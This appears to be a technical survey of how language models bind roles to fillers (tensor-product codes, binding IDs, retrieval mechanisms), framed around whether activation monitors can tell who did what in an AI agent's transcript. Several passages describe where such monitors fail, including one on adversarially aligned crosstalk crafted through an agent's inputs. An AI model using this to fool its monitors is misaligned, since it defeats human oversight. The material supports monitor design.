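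The best decoders work by "explaining away". They make a first guess at every filler, then reread each one after subtracting the guesses for all the others from the vector, which leaves much less crosstalk. Repeating this improves the guesses, unless so many are wrong at the start that the subtraction adds noise. A monitor could use this method only if it had the vectors for everything stored in the activation, including the parts irrelevant to monitoring.

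A trained linear probe can make a milder correction by accounting for overlaps between the stored vectors. According to Frady and colleagues, the best possible linear readout helps when n times M is no larger than about d. It therefore helps with up to about five bindings when there are 1,000 fillers, and up to about 256 when there are 20.

All these error rates are averages over random vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that for a linear readout to be nearly right for every possible combination of stored items, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of items present. With a nonlinear decoder, it only needs to grow roughly in proportion to the number of items, but adding a threshold to a linear probe doesn't help much.

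The number of dimensions d must grow with the square of the number of bindings n when the crosstalk from every binding has the same sign. Two random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d. If the signs of n such overlaps are random, they add up to about √(n/d), but if the signs all agree, they add up to n/√d. For 40 bindings in 5,120 dimensions, that is 0.56 instead of 0.09, which is enough to push a wrong filler past a threshold of 0.5. Such agreement is extremely rare by chance, but someone who can write into an AI agent's inputs might be able to search for it, so the average error is a poor guide to security.

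Structured codes can rule out such failures. Raviv (2024), in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*, uses the condition that any two vectors in the codebook overlap by less than 1/(2n), where n is the number of items stored. The crosstalk then always stays below 0.5, so the decoder can tell without error whether an item is present. For 40 items, the overlaps must stay below 0.0125. Random vectors of 5,120 numbers typically overlap by 0.014, which is too much.

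*Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (Deng and Raviv, 2025) combines two error-correcting codes so that a decoder can exactly recover everything stored in a vector. One version of the design uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, divided into 64 blocks of 64. Each stored item adds one of 64 patterns to each block. The patterns are all at right angles to each other, so the decoder can count exactly how often each one occurs. Any two items share a pattern in at most two blocks. If the vector holds 31 items, an absent item's patterns can therefore appear in at most 62 of the 64 blocks, so the decoder can reject it.

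This version has 262,144 possible items, enough for 1,024 fillers in each of 256 combinations of role and event. It recovers up to 31 different bindings with certainty, along with the number of copies of each. It also tolerates noise that averages less than half the strength of one binding in each block, and a few noisier blocks need not cause a failure. Guaranteeing recovery reduces capacity, since the bound for random codes allows 112 bindings in 4,096 dimensions at 1% error. The guarantee would not quite cover the ten-event plan. These codes show what is possible by design, but there is no particular reason to expect a language model to have learned one.

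### The price of an exact tensor product

A tensor product avoids crosstalk by giving each role its own dimensions. Suppose ten events have four roles each, the 40 event-and-role vectors are at right angles, and each filler has 128 numbers. The tensor product takes 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers, exactly the length of the activation. Unbinding returns every filler without noise, but an eleventh event would not fit. The product also reserves 128 numbers for every role, even an empty one, whereas an empty role in a random code adds no crosstalk.

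Shortening each filler to 36 numbers makes room for 142 roles in the same activation, about as many as the random code holds. The fillers could still be recovered exactly from a noiseless vector, but each would have fewer numbers over which to average out noise from other sources. The random code still has the advantage that nobody has to fix the list of roles and events beforehand. It can draw on thousands of possible roles, as long as only a limited number are in use at once.

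*Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) illustrates the effect of nesting with 1,000 sentence diagrams, each with five levels. With vectors of 128 numbers, the tensor product needs more than 30 billion entries. A fixed-length code still needs only 128, but its signal would be about a third of the noise.

Their own design uses a tensor of fixed size. Its crosstalk is √((n − 1)/D) for a tensor with D entries, the same as for a random code of that length, so its advantage is a smaller codebook. The decoder can test whether a given filler is present, but it can't extract an unknown one.

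Could a cleverer arrangement of vectors get rid of crosstalk without the extra dimensions? Pence and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which shows that it can't do so for every pair. If N vectors of length one share D dimensions and N is larger than D, their average squared overlap is at least

(N − D) / (D(N − 1))

With 1,000 fillers and 40 event-and-role vectors, there are 40,000 possible bindings. In 5,120 dimensions, their typical overlap must be at least 0.0131, and random vectors already come close at 0.0140. Training can still improve on random vectors by changing which bindings overlap. Bindings that often occur together could be at right angles, while pairs that never occur together overlap more.

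### Where a trained model may differ

The figure of 140 depends on several conditions that a trained model has no obligation to meet.

**The formula assumes that the vectors are random and nearly orthogonal.** In a language model, related words usually have similar vectors. If two fillers overlap by c, the chance of confusing them rises to Q(√((1 − c)d/2n)), as if the vector had only (1 − c)d dimensions. In the ten-event plan, an overlap of 0.8 raises this chance from less than one in a trillion to about 0.02%. With 140 bindings, a single rival with that overlap gives a 2.8% chance of error. The formula therefore underestimates errors between similar participants or similar roles. It may overestimate errors between vectors that training has moved apart. Garg and colleagues also show that a probe can read one of two overlapping features perfectly if its weights are at right angles to the other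 feature.

**The decoder has the right codebook.** A monitor has to estimate the filler vectors from examples. If its estimates have a cosine of 0.7 with the true vectors, the signal shrinks to 0.7 times its full strength and the capacity halves, to about 69 bindings. The formula therefore overestimates the monitor's capacity, though not necessarily the model's, because the model's later layers were trained along with the code they read. A short list of candidates raises the capacity. If the monitor only needs to decide whether the model or the user is the agent, the limit is closer to 473 than to 140.

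The formula assumes that all bindings have equal strength. A half-strength binding among full-strength ones can be read at 1% error only if there are no more than 35 of them. In the ten-event plan, the error for such a binding could reach 3.2%. The formula underestimates the error for faint bindings and overestimates it for strong ones, and the harmful event a monitor is looking for may have a faint binding.

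The formula assumes that one vector holds every binding, but a language model can spread its bindings over many activations and retrieve them through attention as needed. Ten activations with four bindings each would have very little crosstalk. The formula therefore underestimates how many bindings the model can keep track of. It also overestimates what a monitor can learn from reading only one activation, because the binding that matters may be in another.

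**The vector holds more than bindings.** The residual stream also carries the current word, the grammar of the sentence and the model's preparations for the next word. The formula ignores this content, so it is too optimistic, perhaps by a lot. Frady and colleagues show that independent noise acts like additional bindings. If the other content behaves like such noise, the 40 bindings of the ten-event plan must supply at least 28% of the activation's squared length to stay within 1% error. If the other content occupies separate directions, a probe can ignore it, but the bindings have fewer dimensions to share. In 512 dimensions, a tenth of the activation's total, a decoder could read 14 bindings, enough for three events with four roles each.

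## Do language models store sentences as role-filler products?

Language models store short sentences built on a template roughly as sums of role-filler products. Such a sum accounts for most of the variation in the activation at the end of the sentence, and editing one product usually changes what the model writes in the expected way. But the roles in these experiments were grammatical positions or places in the word order, so we don't know whether models also encode the agent and the patient as such.

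### Replacing an encoder with a formula

The method is older than today's language models. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) studied recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store what they have read in a single vector. One network, the encoder, read up to six digits. A second, the decoder, had to reproduce them from the encoder's final vector of 60 numbers. If the decoder succeeds, that vector must hold both the digits and their order.

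To find out how, the researchers guessed a set of roles, such as "first from the left", and fitted a TPR. The fit learns a vector for each digit, a vector for each role, and a matrix that converts the grid of products to the right length, adjusting them all to bring the result as close as possible to the network's own vector. For the substitution test, the researchers removed the encoder, fed the TPR's vectors to the decoder without retraining it, and counted how many sequences the decoder still produced correctly.

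For networks that read from left to right, roles that combined a digit's distance from both ends scored over 99%, while distance from the left alone scored 87% and distance from the right alone scored 11%. Networks that combined the digits along a tree matched only roles based on tree positions. Networks that read in both directions matched none of the six sets of roles, but they also reproduced only 83% of the sequences.

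On most tests of four sentence encoders of the time, structured roles did only about as well as a "bag of words", which gives every word the same role. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that these encoders held a bag of words plus some incomplete structure. A pure bag of words is the same for both sentences of the deception pair.

### Six current models and one sentence frame

Zhang and McCoy applied the method to six recent models and called the fitted formula a tensor product encoder. Their sentences all have the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]". With 77 occupations and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call), that makes 29,645 sentences. For "the actor will help the chef", the encoder binds "actor" to the subject role, "help" to the verb role and "chef" to the object role. It adds the products into a grid M and computes

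ĥ = W vec(M) + b

where vec(M) is the grid written out as one long vector, W is a matrix and b is a constant. Training adjusts W, b and the filler and role vectors until ĥ is close to the real activation h.

Three of the six are embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. For the three language models, Zhang and McCoy took the last layer's activation at the full stop, since that token follows every word in the sentence.

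| Model | Kind | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

A share of 0 would mean that the encoder predicts no better than always guessing the average activation. In the language models, the encoder leaves 26% to 36% of the variance unexplained. Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because those models were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

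In sentences this simple, the unexplained part probably has little to do with who did what. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models, including OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small separate network to write out a whole sentence from the activation at its full stop. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network was right every time at every layer they tried. It was also right every time when they replaced the real activation with a tensor-product approximation. Sentences in transcripts contain far more than a subject, a verb and an object, so the unexplained part could matter there.

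### Probes and patches from the same formula

If the formula is right, it should also yield a probe with no further training. Zhang and McCoy construct one by running the encoder backwards. They estimate the grid as W⁺(h − b), where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, then multiply it by the subject role's unbinding vector to estimate the subject's filler vector. Finally, they take the dot product of this estimate with each occupation's vector and pick the occupation with the highest result. Every step is linear, so all three combine into the weights of an ordinary linear probe. Using the object role's unbinding vector instead gives a probe for the object.

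On EmbeddingGemma, the constructed subject probe identified the correct occupation out of 77 in 100% of test sentences, compared with 99.8% for a probe trained in the usual way. The constructed probe was less accurate on ModernBERT, at 89.6% compared with 99.3% for the trained probe. On the three language models, constructed probes largely matched trained ones.

A good fit doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Zhang and McCoy also trained recurrent networks to reverse sequences of six symbols. When their formula replaced the encoder in one type of network, the decoder still reversed 99.96% of the sequences correctly. But a trained linear probe identified the first symbol only 58.7% of the time, and a constructed one 57.3%. The decoder used information that a linear readout couldn't fully recover. Exact unbinding requires that W lose no information, and here W compressed a grid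 of 4,096 numbers into 256.

To test whether language models use this structure, Zhang and McCoy turned to activation patching, an interchange intervention that swaps a whole activation. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". If researchers copy the activation at the right layer and token from the linguist run into the actor run, the model answers "linguist". Zhang and McCoy showed that the second run is unnecessary. They could compute one prompt's activation from the other's by adding the difference that the formula predicts:

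W vec((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)

They measured how far each kind of patch shifted the answer at every layer and token. In all three language models, the scores for constructed and standard patches correlated above 0.999 and differed by less than 0.002 on average.

This is causal evidence for a narrow claim, because the patch replaces one subject with another and never moves a participant between roles. The patch also worked at the subject's own token in early layers and at the prompt's last token in late layers, whereas the constructed probes read activations at the full stop.

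### Products, or one vector per pair?

Much research on how language models work internally assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Such a sum preserves who has which role only if each pairing, such as "actor as subject", is a concept with its own vector. A TPR is also a sum of vectors, but it builds each one from a filler and a role, so the vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share the filler "actor".

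The variance explained doesn't distinguish a TPR from a code with one unrelated vector per filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues point out that a tensor product encoder can give every pair an unrelated vector if its filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and its role vectors at least as many as there are roles. Zhang and McCoy's encoders meet both conditions, with filler vectors of 128 or 256 dimensions for 82 words and role vectors of four dimensions for three roles. Their fit therefore shows only that the subject, the verb and the object each contribute separately to the activation. The constructed probes and patches don't distinguish the two either, because both would work just as well with unrelated vectors, as long as those were linearly independent.

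Results from sparse autoencoders are ambiguous in the same way. These networks break an activation down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang and McCoy trained them without labels on the three language models, and the resulting features detected concepts such as "actor as subject" with an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Features built from the tensor product encoder did at least as well. One would expect this whether the model stores products or a long list of pairs.

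The two accounts differ on whether an encoder can predict a pair that was absent from the data used to fit it. If "musician as subject" and "musician as object" have unrelated vectors, examples of one don't help predict the other. Zhang and McCoy tested this on the three embedding models by withholding seven occupations from the subject position during fitting and seven others from the object position. The encoders explained 95% of the variance in sentences with withheld pairs, compared with 97% in ordinary test sentences. An encoder that couldn't predict the withheld pairs would have missed the variance those participants contribute, so this result is good evidence for shared structure in embedding models.

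McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using lists of five nouns and sentences with two clauses. They scored an approximation as correct only if their reader network could reconstruct the input exactly. If the vectors for pairs were unrelated, the best strategy for an input with n withheld pairs would be to place the familiar words and guess the order of the rest, which succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three pairs. The encoders did much better than chance guessing of this kind in all seven models, except at the first layer in some cases. The encoders failed, as they should, on artificial codes that the researchers had built without shared structure.

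Success depended on a penalty that pushes the encoder to use as few dimensions as possible. In validation runs on three of the models, with five withheld pairs per input, accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty only keeps the encoder from memorising pairs and can't add shared structure to a model's activations. A monitor's decoder could also memorise pairs, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the activations lack a general code for roles.

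The withheld pairs combined words and roles that had each appeared in training. A participant who never appears in the training data has no filler vector, so the result doesn't establish transfer to new entities. It also doesn't show which binding scheme the model uses because, as McCoy and colleagues note, their method can fit any of the major vector symbolic architectures, including those based on circular convolution.

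### Word order, grammar or agent role?

In "the actor will help the chef", "actor" is the second word, the grammatical subject and the agent. Zhang and McCoy used only active sentences for their fits and probes, so the same noun always fits all three descriptions. Their patching prompts add a passive, but the subject role still refers to the subject of the active first sentence. Their numbers would all be the same if the subject role were labelled "agent".

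McCoy and colleagues separated word order from grammar by using more varied sentences, including some with passives, relative clauses or two clauses. At the full stop, roles based on a word's distance from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than roles based on grammar. This held even when they retrained the reader network to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. Neither set of roles included agent and patient.

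Word order is enough to work out who acted if one also knows whether the verb is active or passive, but a linear probe may be unable to combine the two. Suppose that an activation adds one term for the order of the nouns and another for the voice of the verb. Then

h(tiger first, active) + h(panther first, passive) = h(panther first, active) + h(tiger first, passive)

The tiger acts in both sentences on the left and in neither on the right. As with Anna's and Ben's files, no linear probe can classify all four correctly. A linear probe may do better on the model's real code, because passive sentences are longer, so a word's distance from both ends also reflects the voice. Only tests on both active and passive sentences can show whether it does.

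The code at the full stop is also noisy. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, the reader network reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from real activations but 96% from their tensor-product approximations, even though it was trained on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has this structure only approximately, and that the tensor-product formula removes the noise. A monitor would have to read the real, noisy activations.

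Grammatical roles worked better when McCoy and colleagues looked at activations beyond those at the full stop. They gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including arithmetic, running short programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the activations for the varying part of the input with tensor-product approximations. The best approximations used roles specific to the task, such as "subject noun" for sentences, and encoded the earlier words at each token as well as its own. With these, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task, though roles based on word order did almost as well on the language tasks.

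Editing a role also changed the output. In one task, GPT-OSS had to rewrite sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" in the present tense. The researchers subtracted the product for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then wrote about polite economists. This kind of edit worked 98% of the time, and the average across 31 kinds was 90%.

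These edits changed the activations at many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited the activations at only the word's own token, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less often. This suggests that information about roles is spread across more tokens than information about identities. A monitor that reads a single token may therefore identify who is involved but not who did what.

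The researchers also tested whether the edits merely moved words along the sentence. They compared edits that move an adjective from the fifth word to the eighth, but between different grammatical positions. An edit worked 94% to 100% of the time on the sentence structure it was made for. On the other structure, it worked at most 7% of the time when the sentences contained prepositional phrases, but up to 61% when they contained relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore relies on grammatical position, though more in some constructions than in others. The main clauses were all active, so this test doesn't separate subjects from agents either.

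### Is attention a form of binding?

None of these experiments shows how a model builds such a code, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks actually compute tensor products. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention does the binding and unbinding. In an attention block, each token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The block compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to and returns a weighted average of their values, giving more weight to closer matches. In Dhayalkar's reading, the keys are roles, the values are fillers, and the query specifies which role's filler to retrieve.

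The algebra supports the comparison. If the weights were plain dot products, the output would be

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

which is a TPR multiplied by the query, just as in unbinding. Real attention passes the dot products through a function called softmax, which favours the strongest match and so reduces crosstalk. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to hold best when the keys are nearly at right angles and attention concentrates on a few tokens.

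This follows from the arithmetic of attention and would be true even if the keys had nothing to do with subjects or agents. Dhayalkar proposes ways to measure how closely a model follows the analogy, such as inserting known bindings and trying to recover them, but reports no measurements. The sum of products on the right also doesn't have to exist in any single activation, because the keys and values stay with their own tokens. The block passes on a mixture of values without their keys, so the activation that receives the mixture needs some other mark of who had which role.

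An attention block could supply that mark, because it has several parallel "heads", each with its own output matrix. If one head fetched the agent and another the patient, their outputs would add up to B_agent f_doctor + B_patient f_nurse, which is a role-filler code. The full stop could acquire its structure this way, but McCoy and colleagues leave how models produce these codes to future work.

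## How do language models link an entity to its attributes?

In short texts, language models mostly link an entity to its attribute by adding matching marks to the activations of the two words. When a question names the entity, the model uses its mark to find the attribute with the same mark. In longer lists, the marks become harder to tell apart, and models also rely on other clues. The experiments behind this account show how a model links two words, but none shows that the marks record who acted.

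### Adding a mark to each word

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies short texts about where people live. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The task is to name the city Bob lives in. The model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text connects Bob with Thailand, so the connection must be somewhere in the activations.

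They proposed that the model in effect numbers the pairs and adds a vector for the number to both words:

Z_entity = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

Z_attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

Z is the activation at the word, f is its content, and b(k) is the binding ID of pair number k. Alice and France get ID 0, while Bob and Thailand get ID 1. Each ID has one vector for entities and another for attributes, and the two need not be similar as long as the model matches them.

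Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B with interchange interventions, replacing a word's activations at every layer while keeping the other words' activations fixed.

**Factorizability** means that a word's activation holds only its content and its ID, so another word with the same ID can take its place. Suppose a second text begins with Carol in Norway. If researchers copy the activation at "Norway" over the one at "France", the model should answer "Oslo" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob, and it did. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for both the first person and the first country, the model gave all the answers roughly equal probabilities when asked about the original person.

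**Position independence** means that the model does not link words by how close together they are. These models apply position information inside each attention block, so researchers can change where a word appears to be without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two people, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about.

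The **mean intervention** tests the addition itself. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the second and first attributes' activations over 500 samples. The content averages out, which leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this vector to the first attribute and subtracting it from the second should swap their IDs. They did the same for entities and measured how often the model still gave the answer that matched the text:

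| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the attributes' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the entities' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy fell to almost 0 after the swap because the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the swap had merely damaged the activations, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Swapping both sets of IDs restored the right answers, so accuracy depends on whether the IDs match.

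Mixtures of existing IDs also work as IDs. LLaMA-13B could not distinguish two pairs when Feng and Steinhardt gave them IDs that were close together, but it could when the IDs were further apart. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous region, the binding subspace, in which the model confuses two pairs more easily the closer their IDs are.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all the sufficiently large models they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and their interventions worked better in larger models. But Tulu-13B did not use binding IDs in a question format that lists options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive" before a film review to classify. It stored the letter together with the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call "direct binding". Copying the activations at "ative" and the following space from one text to another changed almost all its answers, even though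 those characters were the same in both. Tool calls in transcripts also consist largely of labels and values, so a monitor's designers can't assume that models use binding IDs there.

### Three ways to find the answer

With only two or three pairs, it is hard to tell how the model finds the right one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found three retrieval mechanisms. The positional mechanism selects a group by its place in the list. The lexical mechanism selects the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

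All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers constructed pairs of texts for which the answers would differ. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer.

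| Mechanism | Information in the copied activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of them | No effect | tea |

"Positional" here refers to the order of the groups, whereas Feng and Steinhardt tested position independence by changing the apparent positions of individual words. The two results are compatible because Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs also number the pairs in order, and a word would keep its number when its apparent position changed.

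The reflexive mechanism exists because models process text from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the activation at "pie" can include information about Ann, so the model can answer "What does Ann love?" by looking for a food marked with Ann. It can't answer "Who loves pie?" by looking for a person marked with pie, because the activation at "Ann" can't include information about a word that comes later. Instead, the model copies a pointer to Ann onto "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to Ann.

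Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the copied activation contained the answer "pie" itself. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the first text. If the activation had contained the answer, the model would have answered "cod". It did not, but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later. So the activation at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

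Blocking attention also separated the two mechanisms. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on questions whose answer comes first in its group fell to 6% when the word in the question could not attend to its earlier occurrence or the token after it in layers 8 to 12. Accuracy on questions about the middle word of a group, where the lexical mechanism can work, stayed at 90% even when the word in the question could not attend to any of the listed entities at any layer.

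A monitor should probe the activation at the participant mentioned last. In "the model deleted the backup", for example, the activation at "backup" can both represent the file and hold a pointer to whoever deleted it.

The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two of their ten tasks, and two of those models on all ten. The positional mechanism consistently dominated for groups at the beginning and end of the list, while the other two mattered more in the middle. In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of the answers for middle groups. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism indicated, so the positional signal was present but imprecise. A monitor that used this signal alone could therefore attribute a deletion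 to the agent of a neighbouring event.

To see how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by the three mechanisms, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on i_P, and the weights w_lex and w_ref depend on i_L and i_R. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

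On one task with Gemma-2-2B, these probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula with only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with a single spike lowered the combined formula's score to about 0.85. The 0.95 measures similarity to averages over 150 interventions for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R, and it covers only the candidate answers in the list, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

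Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The same mechanisms remained, but the lexical one weakened as the text got longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Real transcripts are often at least that long, and unlike the filler, their other sentences also contain entities.

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare binding IDs, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates order and lexical signals in the query and key vectors that attention compares. A later change in the text may affect only retrieval. According to *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), after two objects swap places, the model keeps their original representations and redirects retrieval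 to the right binding ID. A probe that reads activations only at the original words would therefore report the arrangement before the swap.

### What makes binding IDs emerge in training

Varied training data seems to matter more than the network's design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The sequences paired arbitrary tokens in new ways, so a network could not succeed by memorising pairs.

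To test for binding IDs, researchers averaged the activations at the final token separately for questions about the first and second entities. Then, for entities that had not contributed to the averages, they subtracted one average from the activations and added the other. If the network relies on binding IDs, its answer should flip to the other entity's attribute. With varied data, the answer flipped every time.

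Li and Webb then restricted some tokens to appearing only as entities in training and others only as attributes. When every token was restricted in this way, the flip rate fell to 44%. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it was 23%. A network without attention also reached 100% on varied data, so this kind of binding can be learned without attention. However, that network received the whole sequence at once, while a language model processes text from left to right.

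A second task shows why correct answers can be misleading. The networks had to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with new tokens. When each token had appeared in only one role in training, either A or B, a network with a small vocabulary scored almost perfectly on similar test sequences. But its flip rate was close to zero, and it failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' usual roles. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal even when trained with fixed roles.

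Text about AI agents has similar regularities. Users usually make requests, models usually act, and files get deleted but never delete anything. Language models are trained on far more varied text than these small networks, so they may well have learned a general code despite these regularities. A probe's training data is usually much narrower, which is another reason to balance how often each entity acts in it.

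### The same ID, but who acts?

A shared ID shows that two entities belong to the same event, but not which role each one has. If "doctor" and "nurse" both carry ID 0, the event could be "the doctor treated the nurse" or "the nurse treated the doctor". A monitor that reads only the IDs could connect the model with a deception, but could not distinguish whether the model deceived someone or was deceived.

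Feng and Steinhardt's tests can't show whether their separate vectors for entities and attributes mark the two sides of a relation, with b_E for one side and b_A for the other. The mean interventions compare b_E(1) with b_E(0), and b_A(1) with b_A(0), but never b_E with b_A. In most of their tasks, the kind of word also shows which side it is on. For example, a country can't live in a person, so the model doesn't need a separate mark to show which one lives in the other. The kind of word wouldn't be enough for "doctor" and "nurse", because each can fill either role.

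Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a representation closer to a role. Their texts gave each entity several attributes, as in "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm." In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activation at an attribute such as "Perm" encoded one number for the entity and another for the relation. Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough to decode both numbers almost perfectly. The attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

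The models also used this grid. When the researchers changed the relation number of an attribute in the question, the model shifted towards the answer for the next relation. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

Such a relation mark could in principle distinguish "treated" from "was treated by" and so reveal who acted. But Dai and colleagues labelled relations by the order in which they first appeared, and did not test reversed events. They found that relations with similar meanings lay close together on the grid, so the marks don't reflect order alone. They leave open what happens when an entity later becomes an attribute, as when a doctor treats a nurse and a pilot then treats the doctor.

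Their decoder also transferred better between some subjects than others. Shifting the activations improved the transfer, but the researchers estimated a separate shift for each cell of the grid from examples in the new subject. A monitor might need similar labelled examples for each new setting.

A single word may also need several marks. If Alice prepares food and Bob eats it, "food" belongs to two relations with different people. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-source models struggle to encode two bindings on one token, while frontier models can do it. Frontier models may succeed by putting the second binding on a neighbouring token. The paper credits Feng and Steinhardt with showing that "prepares" and "consumes" leave partly different IDs on "food", but they did not test this, because each of their tasks used only one kind of relation.

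### Sums and products need different decoders

A model could mark roles in the same way as pairs, by adding a vector for the agent or patient role to each participant's activation. The activation at "nurse" in "the doctor treated the nurse" would then be

h = f(nurse) + b(0) + r_patient

A tensor product would instead store f(nurse) ⊗ r_patient. Both codes keep the role, but they lead to different predictions:

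| Test | Added marks | Tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on a new participant | Works | Works only if the participant resembles those in training |
| Vector that turns an agent into a patient | The same for every participant | Different for each participant |
| Sum of two participants' activations | Loses who had which role | Keeps who had which role |
| One participant in two events | Loses which role belongs to which event | Keeps it, with a vector for each event |

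The first prediction favours added marks because r_agent − r_patient is the same for every participant. The participant's content can still shift a probe's score, so the training data must vary enough for the probe to learn weights that cancel this effect.

The third row is where added marks fail. Suppose that a later token collects both participants' activations. With added marks, "the doctor treated the nurse" becomes

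f(doctor) + r_agent + f(nurse) + r_patient + 2b(0)

and the reverse sentence gives exactly the same sum. Averaging a probe's inputs over all the tokens in a sentence has the same effect, although averaging is a common way to get one vector per passage. A probe should score each participant's token first and combine the scores afterwards.

The last row can arise even at a single token. Suppose the doctor treated the nurse and the nurse then thanked the pilot. If a later mention of the nurse collects both facts, added marks give

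f(nurse) + b(0) + r_patient + b(1) + r_agent

The same code also represents a nurse who treated the doctor and was thanked by the pilot. To keep each role linked to its event, the model has to multiply b(0) by r_patient and b(1) by r_agent before adding the products.

Feng and Steinhardt's mean intervention looks like strong evidence for addition, because one average vector changed the IDs of many different people. But it could also work on a product code if the participants were similar enough. Suppose the code is f ⊗ b(k), the ID vectors have length one and are at right angles, and the content vectors also have length one, with a dot product of 0.8 between any two. The average content vector f̄ then has a dot product of about 0.8 with each participant's f. Adding the average difference between the IDs gives

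f ⊗ b(0) + f̄ ⊗ (b(1) − b(0))

Reading this with f gives 0.8 for the new ID and 0.2 for the old one, so the model would still switch its answer. With a dot product of 0.1, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.9, and the answer would stay the same. Models probably represent first names similarly, so a test on names alone can't show which code the model uses.

Transfer between dissimilar words is more informative. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts with three people and three countries, then added ID vectors estimated from another task. Random guessing would score 0.33.

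| Source of the ID vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| The same people and countries in a different sentence structure | 0.87 |
| People and foods | 0.80 |
| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

Most of the ID carries over even from colours and shapes, which is good evidence for an added mark. Less of it carries over when the words are less similar, as we would expect if the code also had a multiplicative part, but the different sentences in each task might also explain the decline.

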